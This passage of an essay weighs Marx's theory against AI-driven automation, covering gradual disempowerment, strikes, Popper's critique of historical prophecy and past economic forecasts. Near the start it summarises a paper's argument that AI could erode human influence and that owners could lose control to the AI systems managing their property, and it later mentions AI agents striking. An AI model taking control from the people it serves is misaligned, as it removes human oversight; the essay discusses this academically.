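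*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to society as a whole. The paper argues that people influence economies and governments directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because these systems cannot run without them. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders or let the government fall. If AI systems replaced taxpayers, soldiers and officials, elections might continue while governments had less and less reason to respect the results.

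Kulveit and colleagues also expect these losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. This can happen without anyone planning it. Owners could also lose control to the AI systems that manage their property.

The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than some of these forecasts reach. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes and very different results, so revenue alone does not determine how a government treats its people. The Gulf monarchies are also evidence against the idea that people are safe when their labour is needed. Migrants do much of the work there but have few rights, while citizens, whose labour matters less, receive most of the benefits. Citizenship can evidently protect people for a long time. But these governments still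 rely on people to staff their armies and ministries, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if nobody was needed.

### How people might keep some power

The most obvious reply is that people can vote without working. If a few families owned all the machines, nearly everyone else would gain from taxing those families. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They acknowledge that coups happen but argue that once people have formed parties, excluding them becomes harder. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would make it easier, because a government could do without the cooperation of the people it excluded.

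Abundance might also make generous public support cheap. If output grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Drago and Laine accept that this would reduce the harm, but they argue that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might also fear falling behind one that did not. Consumers can influence production only while they have money, and without wages they would depend on the same taxes for it.

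The transition might give some workers more bargaining power for a while. If a company with 1,000 workers makes a profit of $1 million a day, a full strike costs it $1,000 a day per striker. If AI then does nearly all the work, but ten technicians are still essential and profit is unchanged, a strike by those ten costs $100,000 a day per striker. In October 2024, dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts struck for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years, and their new contract kept limits on automation.

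But the ten technicians may use their power only for themselves, since they share fewer and fewer interests with the 990 who have gone. A strike also gives the owner a strong reason to automate the last ten jobs, as Nasmyth did with his engineers. Other workers therefore can't rely on those at bottlenecks to help them.

Jedlička objects more generally that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, although resistance has also changed outcomes in the past. He expects people to react to the prospect of AI before it arrives, and calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity". Displaced professionals may be better able to organise than earlier workers who lost their jobs to machinery. He also thinks the results could differ between countries, and that the European Union might absorb job losses more easily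 because its social protections are stronger.

The Luddites and the English farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s show that resistance is likely, but as Jedlička acknowledges, their direct impact was often short-lived. The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal. If workers expect to lose their power, a permanent right, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies, is worth more to them than a pay rise that ends with the job. They are like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model who can revolt only one year in ten, except that the workers' chance may not come again, so owners have more reason to wait them out.

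### Marxists who disagree about AI

Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, thinks the left is unprepared for class conflict when workers are no longer needed, because many of its writers dismiss AI as hype. He argues that the current approach to AI is on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and stands by his 2023 prediction that it could arrive by 2040. He reasons that learning and using language is a form of thinking, so language models are a direct path to general intelligence. He expects AGI to begin "a new phase of class struggle" and a new economic logic.

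Villarreal criticises the habit of defining intelligence as whatever machines cannot yet do, which the critic Leif Weatherby calls "remainder humanism". His example is a 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1*, which predicted that AI's progress would stall. Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Villarreal concedes that many of these solutions apply known techniques in new places, and he still thinks AI is a financial bubble. Neither point contradicts his main claim, because AI does not need to do original mathematics to replace most office workers.

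Pompougnac doubts that mass displacement is coming. He notes that the number of jobs worldwide has risen since the early 2000s while productivity growth has slowed, and argues that under capitalism people always end up costing less than machines. Clothing companies, for instance, moved production to barely automated factories in Bangladesh. He thinks employers use AI mainly as a pretext and a tool for pressuring workers. Optifye.ai sells a system that films factory workers and compares their productivity in real time.

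The Bangladeshi example follows Marx's rule that cheap labour discourages machinery, but low wages would not protect workers from an AI agent that costs less than they need to live on. Pompougnac's argument about pressure is stronger, because an employer can threaten to replace workers whether or not the AI works well. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026), the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly describes AI as "a cudgel against the working class".

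If Pompougnac is right, AI will go on needing huge numbers of data workers, who could in principle stop it by striking. But if Villarreal is right about AGI, workers may have only a few years left in which strikes can hurt employers.

The philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly suggests that the strikers could be machines. *Free Robot Labour!* (Hughes, 2026) presents Kelly's argument that capitalists will want AI agents to sell their own labour, which would make the agents exploited workers and allies in the struggle against capitalism. This would restore the third premise, since owners would again depend on workers who could refuse to work. But the AI workers would also compete with people for jobs, and it is unclear why they would share their gains with human workers.

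### Who is fighting whom over AI

The dispute closest to Marx's account is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 148 days and was partly about AI. The writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed their work. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot count AI-generated text as source material, since doing so could have reduced a writer's pay and credit. Studios also cannot force writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers comes from AI. The contract did not ban AI or settle whether studios may train it on old scripts.

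Opposition to data centres has different causes. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These problems affect whoever lives nearby, including business owners and people whose pension funds hold technology shares.

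The people on each side vary from one dispute to the next:

| Dispute | Who gains | Who loses or objects |
|---|---|---|
| AI in scriptwriting | Studios, and perhaps audiences | Writers |
| New data centres | AI companies, construction workers, towns that collect tax from them | Nearby residents |
| AI in beginners' office work | Employers, and perhaps experienced staff | People starting their careers |
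| Cheap data labelling | AI companies, and people in rich countries who use the models | Data workers in poorer countries |

Only the writers' strike is clearly a conflict between workers and their employers. In the data centre votes, a construction worker may be on the same side as Meta. Beginners may lose out to older employees as well as to owners, although AI's role in their difficulties is still uncertain. Data workers have a clear complaint against AI companies, but programmers in Paris or San Francisco also benefit from the data workers' low pay.

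A Marxist can reply that owners gain in every row, and that the other divisions help owners by keeping their opponents apart. This fairly describes who profits, but Marx's argument depends on the opponents uniting, and the reply does not show that they will.

They might still do so if enough people came to blame the same cause. Jedlička notes that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI really caused it. He cites surveys in which people disagree about what AI will do to jobs. Pollsters could check whether this disagreement follows class lines by comparing people of the same age and occupation in the same town. If Marx's account fits, those who live on wages should be more hostile to AI than those who live on shares. If age, occupation or distance from a data centre predicts opinion better, the conflict is mainly about something other than class.

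## Whether nineteenth-century theory can support a forecast

In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote of tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results" and told German readers that industrial England showed them their own future. The twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper thought no theory of society could justify such a claim. If he was right, a forecast about AI cannot rest on Marx's laws of history.

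### Popper's objection

Popper distinguished conditional predictions, which state that Y will follow if X happens, from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought natural science typically makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper saw no reason to expect anyone could predict revolutions the same way.

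He also accused Marxists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, but a trend can reverse when circumstances change. If factory employment has grown by 2% a year for fifty years, we need to know why before we can say whether it will keep growing once factories install robots.

Popper's best-known argument is that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because discoveries change it and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay from a free-market institute with no sympathy for Marx, replies that the point about future discoveries is true only by definition. We cannot already have what we define as future knowledge, but we may still be able to predict some of what people will come to accept. The essay adds that even if most of the future is unpredictable, we might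 know one thing about it, such as that capitalism is doomed.

The reply defeats Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but forecasting remains difficult in practice. Deranty and Corbin list studies with different estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation: 47% in the United States within two decades, 54% in Europe and the United States, and 14% across 32 countries. In the study behind the 14% figure, another 32% of jobs had an estimated risk of between 50% and 70%, so including them would raise the figure to 46%. All these numbers depend on guesses about what machines will be able to do.

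A conditional prediction doesn't require a guess about how or when technology will develop. In 1821 Ricardo could work out what would happen to the demand for labour if machines did all the work, although he had no idea how anyone would build such machines and could not have predicted when they would arrive.

### Whether Marx made prophecies

Some philosophers deny that Marx made the mistake Popper described. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws and did not hold many of the views Popper attacked.

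The best evidence for this is *Letter from Marx to Editor of the Otecestvenniye Zapisky*, a reply Marx drafted in 1877 to a critic in a Russian journal who had read *Capital* as a theory of the path every nation must follow. Marx answered that he had described only Western Europe. If Russia was becoming capitalist, he wrote, it would first have to turn many of its peasants into proletarians, and would then suffer capitalism's "pitiless laws". But he thought Russia still had a chance to avoid this.

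Marx's example was ancient Rome, where free peasants lost their land while a few people accumulated great wealth, much as in early modern England. But the Roman poor became an idle "mob" rather than wage workers, and production came to depend on slaves. Marx concluded that very similar events in different surroundings had "led to totally different results".

Marx applied the same reasoning to politics. In his 1872 *La Liberté Speech* in Amsterdam, he said that workers in America, England and perhaps the Netherlands might reach their goal peacefully, because institutions and traditions differed between countries.

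*Capital* is less cautious. Near the end of volume I, Marx wrote that capitalist production begets its own negation "with the inexorability of a law of Nature". Some later Marxists took this literally. Adam Schaff, quoted in Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), held that knowledge of historical laws made prediction part of the science of history. Popper was therefore attacking a position that Marxists really held, and that Marx sometimes held himself. The conditional reading is more useful for AI because we can use it to identify which circumstances to check.

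### The cost of calling it a tendency

A prediction with enough conditions can become impossible to refute. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) said that some early Marxist predictions were testable and false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed.

Marx's law of the falling rate of profit has this problem in its original form. Marx starts the chapter on counteracting influences in *Capital Vol. III Part III* by asking why the rate of profit had not fallen faster. Part of his answer is that mechanisation produces some of these influences. For example, it creates cheap unemployed labour, which makes new luxury trades profitable. He also thought that railways and similar companies, which paid only modest dividends, did not count towards the general rate of profit. If they did, he wrote,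 the rate would be much lower.

Marx concluded that the effects of his law of the falling rate of profit become pronounced "only under certain circumstances and only after long periods". But he did not say how strong each influence on the rate was or how long the periods were, so the law is compatible with a rate of profit that rises, falls or stays level for decades.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that natural scientists protect their theories too. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, two astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Lakatos thought that if nobody had found the planet, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or some other obstacle before they blamed Newton's theory.

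However, the two astronomers had calculated where the planet should be, and another astronomer found Neptune there. A claim about a counteracting influence should meet the same standard. If cheaper machines kept profits up, as a Marxist might argue, profits should have held up best in the industries where the price of equipment fell most relative to the amount each worker used. Economists could check this without assuming the law is true.

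A testable forecast would also have to state its condition, what to measure, the direction of change and the time allowed. For example:

| Prediction | Condition | What to measure | Direction | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve army | AI can do half the tasks in an occupation for less than the wage | Share of people trained for it who have full-time work, relative to similar occupations | Down | 5 years |
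| Falling rate of profit | Equipment per worker rises, new methods cut costs and real wages stay flat | Profit divided by the replacement cost of capital, across the economy | Down | 10 years, from one boom to the next |
| Concentration | Governments do not break up the large AI companies | Share of AI computing capacity that the five largest owners hold | Up | 5 years |

The numbers are only illustrations, but forecasters would have to choose their own before seeing the results. Marx and Okishio would disagree about the second row, because Okishio's theorem implies that the rate of profit should not fall under those conditions. Stating the condition would also show why Song and Milanović make opposite forecasts from the same theory of value, since only Milanović allows for a lasting sector of human work.

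### The political record

At the end of volume I, Marx forecasts that the number of great capitalists will shrink while misery grows among workers. The working class, which industry itself has enlarged, disciplined and united, then revolts, and "the expropriators are expropriated". He expects this to be quicker and less violent than the rise of capitalism, because the many will be taking property from the few. In a footnote he quotes the *Manifesto*'s prediction that shopkeepers, artisans and peasants would disappear as modern industry grew.

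No workers' revolution has overthrown capitalism in any of the richest industrial countries. Communists came to power by revolution in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949, when most people in both countries worked on the land.

In his 1895 introduction to Marx's *The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, Engels admitted that "history has proved us wrong" about the revolutions of 1848, because capitalism still had great room to expand. He still expected the workers to win, but later than he had first forecast, and he now put much more hope in elections. Germany's Social Democrats had increased their vote from 102,000 in 1871 to 493,000 in 1877.

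Social democratic parties eventually governed much of Western Europe, where they helped build welfare states instead of abolishing capitalism. Marx had expected some reform. In his 1867 preface to Capital, he praised England's factory laws and argued that rulers had their own reasons to remove legal obstacles to workers' progress. But he thought reform would only "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs" of a new society.

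The threat of revolution may have helped to prevent one by prompting concessions, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue about the extension of the vote. A Marxist could call these concessions another counteracting influence. Acemoglu and Robinson's version is easier to test, because they specify when temporary payments will be enough and when rulers will have to give up power.

Property has also spread more widely than Marx expected. About two thirds of American households own their homes, and more than half of Americans own some shares, though most of them own very little. A family with a mortgage and a small pension fund still needs a wage, but it has more to lose in a revolution than a Victorian mill worker had.

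Marx was partly right about the middle class. Peasants and independent craftsmen have become a small part of the workforce in rich countries, but a large salaried middle class of managers, teachers, engineers and officials has grown. Marxists can count most of these people as workers, since they live by selling their labour power. Counting them this way supports the prediction that the working class would grow, but makes the prediction that it would unite less plausible, because a surgeon and a cleaner have very different pay and prospects.

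Marx predicted the development of business more accurately. He expected large firms to displace small ones, science to become part of production, and trade to draw every country into a world market. He also expected economic crises to recur, and they have, including in 1929 and 2008.

### Mill, Keynes and Schumpeter

John Stuart Mill made an equally ambitious forecast in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He expected the growth of wealth and population to end in a "stationary state" as profits fell too low to encourage further saving. He thought this might be an improvement, since people could spend less of their lives competing to get ahead.

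Mill also listed forces that could postpone the stationary state, including new inventions and cheap imports, and these have postponed it ever since. Like Marx's law of profit, Mill's forecast is weak because it sets no date by which the predicted outcome must arrive.

John Maynard Keynes made more specific predictions in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression. He predicted that events would disprove the revolutionaries who thought only violent change could help. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, as long as there were no major wars and population did not grow much. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes his view that technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought a 15-hour work week might eventually be enough.

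Project Syndicate (2014) reported that developed countries had become about as rich as Keynes expected, but that most people with jobs still worked an average of 40 hours a week. His income forecast was right despite another world war and substantial population growth. His leisure forecast failed because it depended on what people would do with the gains. If output per hour rises sixfold, someone who works 48 hours a week can keep those hours and earn six times as much, or work 15 hours and earn just under twice as much. Most people have taken more of the gain as income than as leisure, and many employers do not offer the choice.

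The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter predicted in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that capitalism would decline because of its success. Large companies would turn innovation into routine work for teams of specialists, leaving entrepreneurs with little to do. Capitalist societies would also educate many of capitalism's critics. Socialism could then arrive without a workers' revolution.

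Britain's nationalisation of major industries after 1945 seemed to support Schumpeter, but later governments sold most of them. Entrepreneurs also remained important, as the rise of Anthropic shows. Still, AI agents that carry out research would make innovation more routine than any corporate laboratory has, so Schumpeter's mechanism may apply better to AI than to the companies he was writing about.

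Mill, Keynes, Marx and Schumpeter all described plausible mechanisms. Mill allowed for inventions but underestimated how long they would keep growth going. The other three mainly misjudged how people and governments would respond to growth, and anyone forecasting the effects of AI also has to guess at those responses.

### Past job creation as a forecast

In March 2026, Mises Wire's *Artificial Intelligence Hammers in the Final Nail in Karl Marx's Coffin* argued that AI finally refutes Marx. Its first main claim is that Marx's prediction had already failed, because automation has multiplied the value of labour for more than two centuries. Its second is that AI reverses the order of events his revolution required, because it threatens managers and strategists before manual workers.

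The first claim is broadly right about wages since the middle of the nineteenth century, although the early decades were much worse. But as a forecast, it relies on the kind of trend Popper warned about. New jobs appeared because machines left work that only people could do, and AI might not leave such work.

Economists have been wrong before in expecting new machines to affect workers as an earlier one did. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who describe how English workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779. Weaving soon gave the displaced spinners new work, and many economists came to think that every new machine would be equally painless. In May 1817, when weavers' pay was already collapsing, Ricardo still assured the economist John Barton that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man".

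The weavers' experience shows that a run of successful adjustments is weak evidence that workers will adjust again once the next machine can do the work that displaced people were moving into. It does not show that AI will cause lasting unemployment, because British workers did find new kinds of jobs later in the century.

The evidence for the claim about managers is thin. Mises Wire cites an experiment in which an AI system ran a simulated company and often earned more profit than human participants. This suggests that AI can do some managerial work, but not that managers are losing their jobs. The ADP payroll data instead show weaker employment for beginners.

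Marx also described skilled craftsmen losing their work to boys, so he did not think that machines always replaced the lowest-ranking workers first. But the essay identifies a problem for his theory of revolution. If AI displaces an office manager while an electrician's pay rises, the two may have little reason to unite.

It adds that AI lets one entrepreneur do what used to require an organisation. This is a benefit while AI still needs someone to direct it. Under full automation, AI could run the business without the entrepreneur, who would then need to own capital to gain from it.

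### Acemoglu's objection to grand theory

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize for research on institutions, criticises both Marxist language and confident forecasts about AI. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a June interview in which he rejected "quasi-Marxist oppressed/oppressor dynamics applied to everything". He called "capitalism" a useless word because it suggests that Sweden, Egypt and the United States follow one model. He prefers to ask whether a country's institutions let most people take part in the economy or let a few extract wealth from the rest.

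Acemoglu uses the same industrial history as Marx and shares his concern about who has power at work. But unlike Marx, he and Johnson state the conditions under which machinery helps workers. Their theory is therefore consistent with machinery affecting workers differently in Sweden and Egypt.

Acemoglu also estimates that AI can profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term and will add 1% to 1.5% to GDP. He thinks much larger gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. Such forecasts can become outdated quickly, given how much OpenAI's agents improved during 2026.

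Acemoglu also warned that if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs, social peace would be at risk, and that "wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions". Taken alone, this is the sort of historical generalisation that Popper distrusted, but Acemoglu immediately added that revolutions are unpredictable and that social media might make a difference.

### When an old mechanism still applies

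The age of a theory matters less than whether its conditions still hold. Marx's main predictions assumed at least six things about the society he was studying:

| Condition | Does it hold in rich democracies now? | Would it hold under full automation? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people depend on wages | Mostly, though pensions and benefits support many | No, because few people would have paid work | Reserve army, strikes |
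| Private owners hold the machines | Mostly | Only if governments keep it that way | Concentration of wealth |
| Firms compete and can copy each other's methods | Partly, because few firms supply advanced chips and leading models | Uncertain | Pressure to mechanise, falling prices |
| Pay is close to subsistence | No, for most workers | Possibly, for any paid work that remained | Absolute impoverishment |
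| Workers cannot vote | No | No, unless rulers took the vote away | Revolution as the only remedy |
| Only people can do the work machines leave over | Mostly | No | Rehiring from the reserve army, power to stop production |

Marx's account of why firms mechanise depends on private ownership and competition. It therefore applies to AI wherever rival firms can buy similar systems, and could keep applying until no labour is left to replace.

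The reserve army also depends on employers expecting to hire again, so it would be a mistake to extend Marx's theory of wages to full automation, even if the theory had been accurate about Victorian England.

Marx's prediction of revolution depends on more of the conditions than any other prediction does. Most workers in rich democracies are no longer paid near subsistence or denied the vote, which may help explain why revolution did not come. Full automation would also take away workers' power to stop production, but it might bring back severe poverty. The failure of Marx's forecast so far is therefore weak evidence about a society in which most people can vote but earn no wages.

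Marx's Roman example is closer to that society than Lancashire was. Rome's landowners had slaves, so they had less need to hire the peasants who had lost their land. Machines could similarly reduce owners' need for hired workers, without slavery. But Rome's poor were still citizens, and the state supplied many of them with cheap or free grain, so citizenship still benefited them after demand for their labour fell.
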